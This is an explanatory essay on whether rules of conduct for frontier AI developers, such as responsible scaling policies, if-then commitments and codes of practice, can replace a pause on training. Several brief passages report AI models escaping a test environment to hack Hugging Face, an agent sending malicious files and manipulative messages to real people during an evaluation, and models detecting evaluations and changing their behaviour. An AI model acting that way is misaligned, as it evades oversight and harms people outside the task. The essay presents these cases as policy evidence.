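# Can rules of conduct for AI developers take the place of a pause?

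## What counts as a pause, and what counts as a rule of conduct

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own executives have argued about whether these developers should pause, which means to stop training more capable models for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold. Some want a pause, while others think rules of conduct can protect people at least as well. A rule of conduct is any stated standard for how a developer may build or release AI. The term covers companies' own safety policies, joint pledges by several companies, codes of practice and statutes.

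Rules of conduct came first. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published the *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), 23 short statements about how people should develop AI, which grew out of a conference it held for AI researchers. The institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), later brought the call for a pause to a wide public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a middle course called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without halting it.

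### How a frontier model comes about

A company first trains the model, using an enormous amount of computing power to adjust its internal numbers (its weights) until it predicts text and other data well. The company then trains it further on tasks and on examples of the behavior the company wants. Next, staff start using the model inside the company to write code, run experiments and test it. This stage is called internal deployment, and it usually continues after the public has access. The last stage is release, when customers can use the model through an app or a paid connection, or anyone can download the weights.

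Different dangers call for safeguards at different stages. METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave an example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, METR argued, the developer needs strong information security before it can safely build the model, because a thief could copy the weights. METR said the developer also should not deploy the model, even to its own staff, without monitoring and restrictions that stop it from helping with weapons.

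A rule that takes effect only at release does not restrict any of that earlier work. For example, the voluntary commitments that Microsoft (2023) published include a promise to deploy tools that help the public identify AI-generated audio and video. The promise is useful, but a company could keep it while training any model it liked and using it in-house.

Serious incidents also happen before release. Dexter Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*, describes two that occurred during testing in 2026. OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another technology company. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that an AI agent had sent malicious files and manipulative messages to real people during a safety evaluation.

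Internal deployment matters even more once models can help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly for this reason. A developer could obey any ban on release and still do what worries him by keeping its best model from the public and using it to help build the next one.

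### Three things people call a pause

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter is the standard example of a halt for a fixed term. In it, the institute asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors," and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, so that any system following the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." Other AI research could continue. The institute also wanted developers to help policymakers set up new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

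By early May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The count is a rough measure of support for the letter's exact terms. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organizers acknowledged that not all signatories agreed with them fully, and that someone had added false names before publication. The letter also gave no unit for measuring "more powerful than GPT-4", so a lab could have disputed whether the request covered a given training run.

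A halt that lasts until certain conditions are met has no set end date. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which more than 106,000 people have signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, usually understood as AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Such a halt could end in a year or never, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge when the consensus is broad enough. Its threshold is also much higher than the 2023 letter's, so a developer could train many models more capable than today's before anyone agreed that the next one would be superintelligent.

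Pacing is the loosest of the three, and Amodei distinguishes it from the others by saying that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Companies would take adequate time to align their models (make them reliably pursue what their developers intend) and to safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Tilo quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who similarly hopes that "voluntary slowdowns" will become commonplace until the industry has shared safety bars. Pachocki's version partly resembles the conditional halt because the slowdown has a stated end.

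A halt does not always delay AI development more than a slowdown does. If a developer would reach some level of capability in twelve months at its present speed, a six-month halt would move that date to month eighteen, or earlier if researchers spend the halt preparing and then catch up. Working at half speed from the start would move it to month twenty-four. A halt is clearer, though, because a company either is training a more capable model or is not, while a half-speed rule needs an agreed measure of speed.

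### What a rule can demand

Rules of conduct differ most in how much they require. The vaguest are broad principles, such as those on the Asilomar list. Principle 5 is that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 21 is that planning and mitigation should match the expected impact of a risk. Principle 22 would put AI systems that rapidly improve or copy themselves under "strict safety and control measures." The organizers kept a principle only if 90 percent of the scientists at the conference agreed with it, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. That threshold probably explains much of the vagueness, because a sentence that nine in ten researchers will accept is unlikely to contain a number or a deadline.

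The principles are hard to apply. Self-improvement of the kind Principle 22 covers is now starting at Anthropic and across the industry, according to Amodei. Yet a critic trying to hold a company to the principle would find no specific measures, no level of capability at which it begins to apply, and nobody responsible for deciding. The Future of Life Institute had the same problem with Principle 20. It opened its 2023 letter by quoting the principle, which says people should plan for and manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources," and then complained that this was not happening.

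An if-then commitment is much more specific. The developer promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place before work continues. Companies publish these commitments under names such as responsible scaling policy, and supporters regard them as a conditional pause. METR valued them for moving developers from "broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments." A company has to write down which capabilities it could not handle today, which tests would reveal them and what it would do next.

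Duties to test and disclose require developers to provide information. In 2023 Microsoft promised to follow the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and to attest to its customers that it did so. Such duties can expose a danger and embarrass a company into acting, but a developer that publishes an alarming test result and carries on has still complied.

Limits on pace directly restrict how fast companies make AI more capable. They include waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to make later models more capable, and compute allocation rules, which cap the share of computing power that goes to improving capabilities. The idea is older than the current debate about pacing. In the 2023 letter, the best-known call for a halt, the Future of Life Institute drew on an earlier argument for limiting pace. It quoted a statement from OpenAI that it might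 at some point be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast the computing power behind new models grows, and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

### Who can hold a developer to it

The same demand can be nearly ineffective or quite strong, depending on who enforces it. Tony Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) uses an account of accountability from the scholar Mark Bovens that helps to distinguish these cases. Accountability requires that overseers can observe what the developer does, that a competent body can require the developer to justify it, and that this body can impose consequences.

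A company enforcing its own policy knows the most about its own conduct and could stop a training run the same day. But it also decides whether it has complied, and it can rewrite the policy. METR therefore wanted company policies to let outsiders check whether a developer was keeping its commitments, and to rule out rushed or opaque changes.

Rival developers can copy each other's good practices and shame bad ones. Amodei calls the hoped-for result a race to the top, in which competition pushes companies toward safer habits. But rivals cannot compel each other, and he concedes that some agreements among competitors to slow down are legally difficult without government support.

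The public can sign letters, complain to politicians and take its business elsewhere, but it mostly learns what companies or their staff choose to reveal. In September 2026, for example, the former Anthropic employee Jacob Coxon told the BBC that people at the company were "genuinely terrified" by the speed of progress.

Auditors fix the information problem. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. The comparison slightly overstates the evaluators' power, because a bank supervisor reports to an authority that can punish the bank, and an auditor without such backing can only report.

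Consequences that a company cannot decline come from the state. Rost's example of all three conditions working together is the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI. The agency reviews evidence before a device reaches the market, holds public advisory committees, and can order recalls or withdraw a product's authorization. Rost compared six arrangements of this sort and judged frontier developers' voluntary commitments to have the weakest institutional design, while noting that these commitments are what govern the most capable AI systems. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's, but a power to order recalls is clearly stronger than a commitment in a company blog post.

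Different bodies can enforce the same demand. A legislature can copy an if-then commitment from a company's website into a statute word for word, which changes who can forgive a breach. METR had something like this in mind in 2023, when it hoped that voluntary policies would serve as practice for audits and regulation, and wrote that it did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

### Rules for developers and rules for models

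Some documents with "conduct" in the title cover the AI model's behavior and very little of the company's. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for MAI, the family of models it builds itself, and opened a six-week public consultation. A revised version, due toward the end of the year, is to guide its model development from 2027. The code's stated overriding objective is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI." Microsoft wants its models to support people without replacing them and to avoid imitating consciousness, and it rejects legal personhood or rights for AI.

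All of this describes what a finished model should be like. Microsoft could follow the code fully and still train its next model twice as fast, or train five at once, because the code doesn't limit how capable the next model may be or how soon it may arrive. The company sees no conflict between human control and speed. Microsoft AI described its program in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, and a statement in Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* pairs the benefits of such a system with "also accelerating technology at the same time."

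The line between the two sorts of rule is a little blurred. Microsoft calls the code its primary governing document for how it trains MAI models, and says the code also informs its technical controls, monitoring and organizational culture but does not replace its safety, legal or governance processes. Microsoft's rules for itself as a developer are in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Under that framework, it keeps a list of high-risk capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and models the risk from each one to guide its testing. A model's code could slow a developer if the company also promised to stop work on any model that failed to meet it, but that promise would be a rule for the developer, and the code would only supply the standard.

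### Five tests for a substitute

If a rule of conduct is to do the work of a pause, it has to answer five questions.

1. Does it take effect before the dangerous step? The step may be training or internal use, well ahead of release.
2. Can someone measure the trigger? METR warned in 2023 that the science of testing for catastrophic risks was very new, and that tests might miss early signs or raise constant false alarms.
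3. Can the company that made the promise revoke it?
4. Does it cover rivals? METR feared that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones moved ahead as fast as they could. Companies often answer this worry with an escape clause, a term that lets a company relax its safeguards if a competitor goes ahead without equivalent ones. METR suggested a narrower version. A developer might continue scaling up if it believed that the risks from other developers' scaling were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Even a clause this strict leaves the rivals uncovered, and it lets the cautious developer carry on too.
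5. Does anyone put the time gained to use? Amodei says he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thinks current models are rich enough to study that extra time would now be worth having.

The same questions apply to a pause. The 2023 letter is strong on timing, rivals and how the time would be used, but weak on measurement.

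To see how the tests work, suppose a developer makes a promise on its website. Before starting any training run that uses more than three times the computing power of its largest previous run, the developer will have an outside auditor give its newest model 100 AI research tasks. If the model completes more than 50 of them unaided, the developer will wait 90 days before starting the run.

The promise is better timed than any release rule because it applies before training. But it doesn't restrict internal deployment. The company can spend the 90 days doing research with the model that has just shown it can do research, then begin on day 91 with better methods than it had on day one. It could also start a run at 2.9 times the old size without any test.

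Of the two numbers that make up the trigger, the computing power is a matter of record, but the score is less reliable. It depends on who picks the tasks, and Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior. A single task can also decide whether there is a three-month delay, because the delay applies at a score of 51 but not at 50.

The company can easily revoke its promise. If the model scores 60, the company can raise the threshold to 80 that same week. The promise does not bind rivals, and it does not specify what anyone should do with the time gained. The real delay may also be shorter than the promised one. If the company promised to wait 90 days but needed 60 of them to prepare its data and chips anyway, the real delay is 30 days.

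Each weakness can be fixed. The company could agree not to use the new model for capabilities research during the wait, and the auditor could keep the tasks secret. A legislature could write the rule into law for every frontier developer, which would address revocation and rivals inside its jurisdiction, but not rivals abroad. The rule could also require the auditor to confirm, before the run begins, that the company has finished a specified piece of safety work. That last change would make the 90 days a minimum and turn the rule into a halt until conditions hold.

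## The view that conditional rules are the better kind of pause

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that people who want a pause should get its restart condition written into responsible scaling policies (RSPs). He built his case for these if-then commitments on the point that anyone who asks for a pause presumably has some idea of what would make it safe to resume.

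Several people made this case in the autumn of 2023. METR published the general design and credited much of it to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped with the framing. Some of them had a stake in the outcome. Hubinger had helped draft Anthropic's policy, and Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies could keep training under the proposed rule but not under an immediate pause, though these ties don't make the arguments wrong.

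The view comes from the 2023 texts. Its chief example was Anthropic's RSP, which the company replaced in February 2026 with what it called "a comprehensive rewrite."

### How the rule works

A developer first names a dangerous capability precisely enough to test for it. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky's example of such a "tripwire" was a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. He suggested, as a rough guide, that the person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might mean more than 10 percent.

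Nobody can run the conclusive experiment, which would be to give amateurs a model and see whether they released a weapon, so developers use substitutes. They can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with a harmless germ, or have a human expert play the part of the model to find out where amateurs most need help. Most often they ask the model questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is unlikely to help much with making a weapon. A good score is weaker evidence, since the model may have memorized similar questions.

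Hubinger thought developers could already test reliably whether a model could do something if it tried, given careful engineering and some extra training to bring out its full ability. He did not think anyone could yet test whether a model would try. Readers objected that people keep finding new ways to get more out of existing models, so a test might miss abilities that users discover later. Hubinger conceded that he had probably overstated his claim, but he still thought the problem was manageable.

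The developer then has to decide how often to test. In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months. Effective compute is roughly the computing power a model would have needed to reach its current ability if training methods had not improved. It therefore rises with better methods as well as with more chips. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give warning while effective compute could still grow sixfold before reaching the dangerous level. A model just under the warning line could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the dangerous level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4).

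Each capability also needs matching safeguards. Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI safety levels (ASLs), and treated the risk of possessing a model separately from the risk of using it. It placed its then-best model at ASL-2. To train a model at the next level, ASL-3, it would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the weights, and that a state could do so only at significant expense. Before anyone used the model, even inside the company, it would have to withstand red-teaming, in which experts spend dozens of hours on each type of threat trying to get dangerous help from it.

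If a test raised an alarm before the security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If it judged the alarm false, it could write new tests, get its board to approve the change and continue. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay stopped until the security was in place. If the model had already reached that level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a halt.

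### A worked example

Suppose a developer's best model has an effective compute of 4 units. On March 1, 2028, the developer starts training a larger one, which gains 8 units a month and should reach 64 units on November 1. The developer has promised to run a test of 200 laboratory problems when the new model reaches 16 units. If the model solves more than 120, training must stop until a specified security upgrade is complete.

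The model reaches 16 units on May 1 and solves 131 problems, so training stops. The security team finishes its upgrade on July 1. The halt has lasted 61 days, and the run now ends on January 1, 2029.

The halt lasts from the day the test triggers it until the safeguards are ready, so there is no halt if the safeguards are ready first. If the team had finished on April 15, training would not have stopped. If it had needed until March 1, 2029, the halt would have lasted 304 days. Two developers with equally dangerous models could therefore face very different delays, and the better prepared one might face none. Supporters see this as a strength because they care more about getting the safeguards than about the delay.

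The rules set a separate condition for release. Suppose that in January the red team can still get the finished model to help with a weapon, and the developer needs another 59 days, until March 1, to fix this. Neither customers nor staff can use the model before then. Meanwhile, the developer could start training the model's successor, because the security upgrade is already in place.

All of this depends on whether the developer set the warning line in the right place. If the danger began at 14 units, the model would have passed it before the May test. Anthropic ran into a version of this problem within a year. In October 2024 it acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that it could not use its methods to predict such margins with confidence.

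### A halt that skeptics can accept

METR designed RSPs to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops where dangers appear and otherwise continues. People who think the danger will come soon can therefore expect strong safeguards soon, while those who think it will come much later, or never, can expect developers to have to do little more than testing.

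Conditional rules are also easier to agree on because, as Hubinger pointed out, the strictest conditions apply only to future, more powerful models. In his view, companies and governments are much more willing to give up gains they might make later than gains they already have.

Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at somewhere between 10 and 90 percent if developers built very advanced AI soon and in roughly the way they were going. He wrote that the world would pause immediately if it were all up to him. His ideal pause would cover large training runs, the most important chips, and research into better algorithms.

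Karnofsky doubted that campaigning would produce such a pause. He thought it might instead produce a partial one, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that left chipmakers and algorithm researchers free to continue. When the ban ended, developers could combine the new chips with the new methods and advance much faster than before. Christiano had a similar worry about a pause that covered only the West and did not restrict hardware. Karnofsky did think, with very low confidence, that a US law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good if it had broad public support and was meant to last until there was a scientific way to limit the risks.

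He saw RSPs as a compromise that more people could support. He also noted that someone can agree that certain test results would justify a pause without agreeing that only those results would. The agreement might still break down when it mattered, because a skeptic who had accepted the principle could deny that a particular model had met the conditions for a pause.

### A known way to restart

Hubinger complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy and did not say what would end it. He also claimed that nobody was willing to defend the Future of Life Institute's six-month version. In the discussion of *RSPs are pauses done right*, one reader offered to defend it. Another said that "pause" was clear enough, since it meant that developers stop building cutting-edge models, and that RSPs were only slightly less vague.

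That criticism was partly fair. Anthropic had described the conditions for ASL-3 in detail, but it had not defined ASL-4 and had promised only to define it before training an ASL-3 model. Hubinger said that for models that might be capable of taking control from humans, developers should admit they did not yet know which tests could show that a model was safe, and leave a space in their policies for those tests.

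He hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would eventually provide the test. A developer could continue if researchers understood its model well enough to rule out hidden deception. Otherwise it would have to wait, and would have a strong reason to move money and staff from building larger models to interpretability.

In the most dangerous cases, a conditional rule could lead to an indefinite pause. METR accepted this, writing that a developer might commit to one if its AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly create that danger. Hubinger suggested that people who wanted a permanent stop should pursue it through RSPs, by demanding conditions that were practically impossible to meet.

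### Pressure to finish the safeguards

Security work is easy to postpone when nothing depends on it. Under an RSP, a late safeguard delays the next model, so the people most eager to train that model have a reason to finish the safeguard. Anthropic (2023) described solving safety problems as "a way to unlock further scaling" when it announced its policy.

That November, Amodei said in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that Anthropic's security, red-teaming and interpretability teams, among others, had greatly increased hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready for the first ASL-3 models. He advised other companies to make clear to staff that missing a safety deadline would affect training and product launches. He had spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the policy for three months, and a co-founder had spent half of theirs.

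The rule also helps companies plan. A company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years, for example, can work out how many security engineers to hire this year.

There is some evidence that the pressure worked. Anthropic (2026) reported that the need to meet its ASL-3 standard had led it to build increasingly accurate classifiers, programs that scan users' inputs and the model's replies to block help with weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and nobody can know what it would have built without the policy, but the classifiers are the kind of concrete product that supporters had predicted.

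But when a whole company is waiting to resume training, the same pressure can also give its staff a reason to call the safeguards good enough, or to decide that the test gave a false alarm. Under version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company made both judgments itself.

### A text for legislators

METR saw voluntary policies as practice for regulation and also expected them to supply regulators with experienced people to hire. Amodei told the 2023 summit that RSPs were a "prototype" for regulation. He wanted governments to turn the best parts of several companies' policies into testing and auditing requirements. He did not want them to copy Anthropic's policy word for word, since it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed.

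Hubinger had a political reason for starting with companies. He argued that governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of firms have accepted a safety standard and the other 20 percent are ignoring it, because the remedy is obvious. He also thought that winning modest commitments from companies would bring influence, which would make it easier to win stronger ones from governments.

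Some prominent scientists supported the idea as a stopgap. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on major AI companies to publish detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, until regulation was complete. Regulators would then draw on the best of these commitments to set standards for every company. But they also wanted governments to go well beyond turning company policies into law, and to be ready to license AI development and halt it in response to worrying capabilities.

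Karnofsky sketched a timetable in September 2024. More institutions would publish voluntary commitments over the next one to two years, and formal industry standards and outside audits would then receive more emphasis. Policymakers might be able to write regulations based on proven practices in as little as about two years, or by around autumn 2026.

### The race to the top

An RSP binds only the company that adopts it. Amodei hopes a race to the top will influence the rest of the industry, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he explains how he promotes it through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. When they accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates do this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the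 practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

Amodei acknowledges a tension in this strategy. A company in the lead can put more pressure on its rivals to follow its example, but being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

The basic format of the RSP spread to other companies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the RSP's announcement. Karnofsky noted that by September 2024, sixteen companies had said they intended to produce one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes if-then commitments as a key part of such frameworks.

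Companies adopted the promise to stop much less widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they would put development on hold if their safeguards proved insufficient. No company scored above 50 percent, and eight scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI committed to halting development at its critical capability level, while xAI said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system in some circumstances. Under Amazon's framework, as summarized in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the company holds back public deployment when a model reaches a threshold, which would not by itself stop training or internal use.

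Amodei's recruiting mechanism may help explain this pattern. A job candidate can easily see whether a company has a safety policy, and a rival can publish one with little effort. The candidate will find it harder to judge whether the company would really stop training, and a rival that copied that promise could lose months of work. If so, competition for staff spreads policies and easy safeguards more readily than halts in training.

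Amodei does not want RSPs to lead to a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable." Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of the effort. Hubinger therefore promised more with his slogan than some of his allies were aiming for.

### Limits the authors stated themselves

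Hubinger said in the discussion of his essay that he did not think RSPs were sufficient or that campaigning for a pause was bad. METR edited its page in October 2023 because readers worried that it presented RSPs as a good substitute for regulation. Some also worried that it presented conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, supposing the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

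Christiano also wrote that voluntary RSPs were no substitute for regulation. He did not expect every company to adopt them or outsiders to have adequate oversight, and he thought the public should demand more safety than developers were likely to offer. He supported RSPs partly because he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought they made it less likely.

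Karnofsky warned in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not, in the long run, stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become cheaper to build, which would bring in developers who had made no commitments. He thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, because no single test result shows when to act. If AI became extremely dangerous within a few years, he wrote, nobody should assume the commitments would be ready in time.

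Christiano thought a very good RSP, implemented effectively, might cut the risk roughly tenfold, and that a lasting global pause that included hardware would cut it further. If the risk of extinction started at 10 percent, a tenfold cut would leave 1 percent, and he agreed that people could reasonably object to calling a private company "responsible" when it imposes a risk of that size.

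## The view that only a halt is enough

People who want a halt would still find a 1 percent risk of extinction unacceptable, even if responsible scaling policies (RSPs) had cut it from 10 percent. They also doubt that anyone could show the risk had fallen that far. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent. People who share this worry think that RSPs and similar rules let companies keep building more dangerous models while sounding careful.

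### A ban with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the best-known current call for a halt. It was launched publicly on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports development and scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably."

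Soon after the launch, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō, and has since passed 106,000. Among the signatories, the Future of Life Institute lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, seven former members of Congress from both parties, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The institute said it wanted to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It did not propose a way to enforce the ban.

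The Statement reverses the burden of proof. Under an RSP, a developer keeps training unless a test reveals a danger, so anyone worried about a danger the tests don't cover has to prove it exists. Under the Statement, a developer may not build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. Read literally, "will be done safely" is also a higher standard than "can be done safely", because a sound method would not be enough if scientists expected a hurried company to skip it.

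### Risk management without a limit on risk

Simeon Campos, who had worked on AI standards for about ten months, made the most detailed early case against RSPs. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023), he compared them with ordinary practice in dangerous industries, where a company first decides how much risk it will accept, in both likelihood and severity. It then lists everything that could go wrong, estimates each risk, and changes the project until every risk is under the limit. After that, it monitors the risks and reports to the people who bear them.

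Campos argued that RSPs skip the first step, which is to state the probability of disaster that a company will tolerate. Instead, they name capabilities to test for. One proposed tripwire was a model that let most people with a life sciences degree work on a biological weapon as effectively as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if only 10 percent of those people could do it, which nobody can answer without a limit on the risk itself. He also objected to Anthropic's statement that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world. That could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure.

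An invented example shows what he wanted instead. Suppose independent experts estimate a 20 percent chance each year that a state steals a model, a 10 percent chance that the stolen model then reaches people trying to make a biological weapon, and a 5 percent chance that those people cause a catastrophe. The yearly risk from theft is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.1 percent. If the company's limit is 0.01 percent, it has to cut the chance of theft to 2 percent, reduce the risk another way, or stop. Under an RSP, the company only has to install the security it promised, whether or not that brings the risk below a set limit.

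Campos asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause extinction. Their answers were several times above 1 percent, and as high as 5 percent, though his sample was small and informal. For comparison, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage, a far less serious outcome, to 1 in 10,000 a year. Anthropic has had ASL-3 safeguards in force since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, because even at 5 percent a year the chance of avoiding extinction for eighteen months would be about 93 percent.

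Campos was harshest about the escape clause METR had suggested for companies worried about less careful rivals, which he called the "white knight clause." He pointed out that every developer thinks of itself as one of the good ones, so every developer could use it. A company that used the clause would have to explain itself to the government, but he thought a government so inactive that it needed a company to rescue it was unlikely to deter anyone.

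His remedies were milder than a ban. He wanted companies to rename RSPs "Voluntary Safety Commitments", state that they were not a basis for public policy, and let independent experts estimate the risk. But he also held that a company fails at risk management if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Applying that principle strictly to models that nobody understands well leads to a halt.

Evan Hubinger, replying to Campos, agreed that the RSPs of the time were insufficient. He thought the real disagreement was over whether putting them into law would make stronger regulation easier to pass later.

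### Safeguards that nobody can specify

Many people in the industry now favor a stricter kind of conditional rule, based on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. If outside auditors found the argument unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns. In principle, this rule puts the burden of proof on the company.

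Alek Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that if-then rules would not work as intended in practice. According to Westover, nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so the rules can't specify what developers must show once a model reaches that level. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let progress continue. Westover expected companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval."

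An auditor could respond to the same ignorance by rejecting every safety case, which would turn the rule into a halt. Westover listed an overlong pause among the smaller risks of the approach. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how auditors will behave when a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is waiting for their decision.

Westover's other main complaint would apply even if auditors could identify every harmful deployment. A dangerous training method can be stolen from the company that discovered it, even if the company never deploys anything. Westover compared waiting for a model to fail its safety case to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver might know exactly where the edge is and still go over because the brakes are weaker than expected. Rivals and foreign governments also have little reason to believe a promise to stop later, whereas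 they can see what a company gives up by stopping now.

### The best company may not be good enough

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, rejected Amodei's argument for a race to the top because he considers Anthropic's "top" "still woefully inadequate." If he is right, every other company could copy Anthropic perfectly and the result would still be unsafe. In that case, Mowshowitz argued, the benefits of Anthropic's strategy don't justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

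Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too serious. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face. If he is right, even the most careful company is careful only compared with its competitors.

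In 2023, Yoshua Bengio backed detailed if-then commitments as a stopgap until regulation was complete. In a later open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He did not expect sufficient regulation in time, even though the companies were asking for it.

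Bengio granted that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. He also has an interest in where they go next, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that stays under human control, and he wrote that it lacks "time, and people like you." He did not dwell on how departures could affect the companies. Safety staff run the tests and object to bad decisions, so if the most worried of them leave, a company's rules could become weaker still.

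### No chance to learn from the worst mistake

Most safety rules improve through failure. Campos noted that aviation standards became strict over decades, through "crashes after crashes." RSP supporters likewise describe early policies as first versions to build on, but improving rules this way only works if people survive the accidents.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, bases its case for a halt on the risk of an accident that humanity would not survive. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), members of MIRI's governance team, wrote that humanity could probably survive AI-assisted wars, cyberattacks and even engineered diseases, but could not recover from AI systems that permanently took control. They compared their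 plan with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which people generally credit with limiting the spread of nuclear weapons even though India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired them. They argued that even one such exception would be too many for superintelligence.

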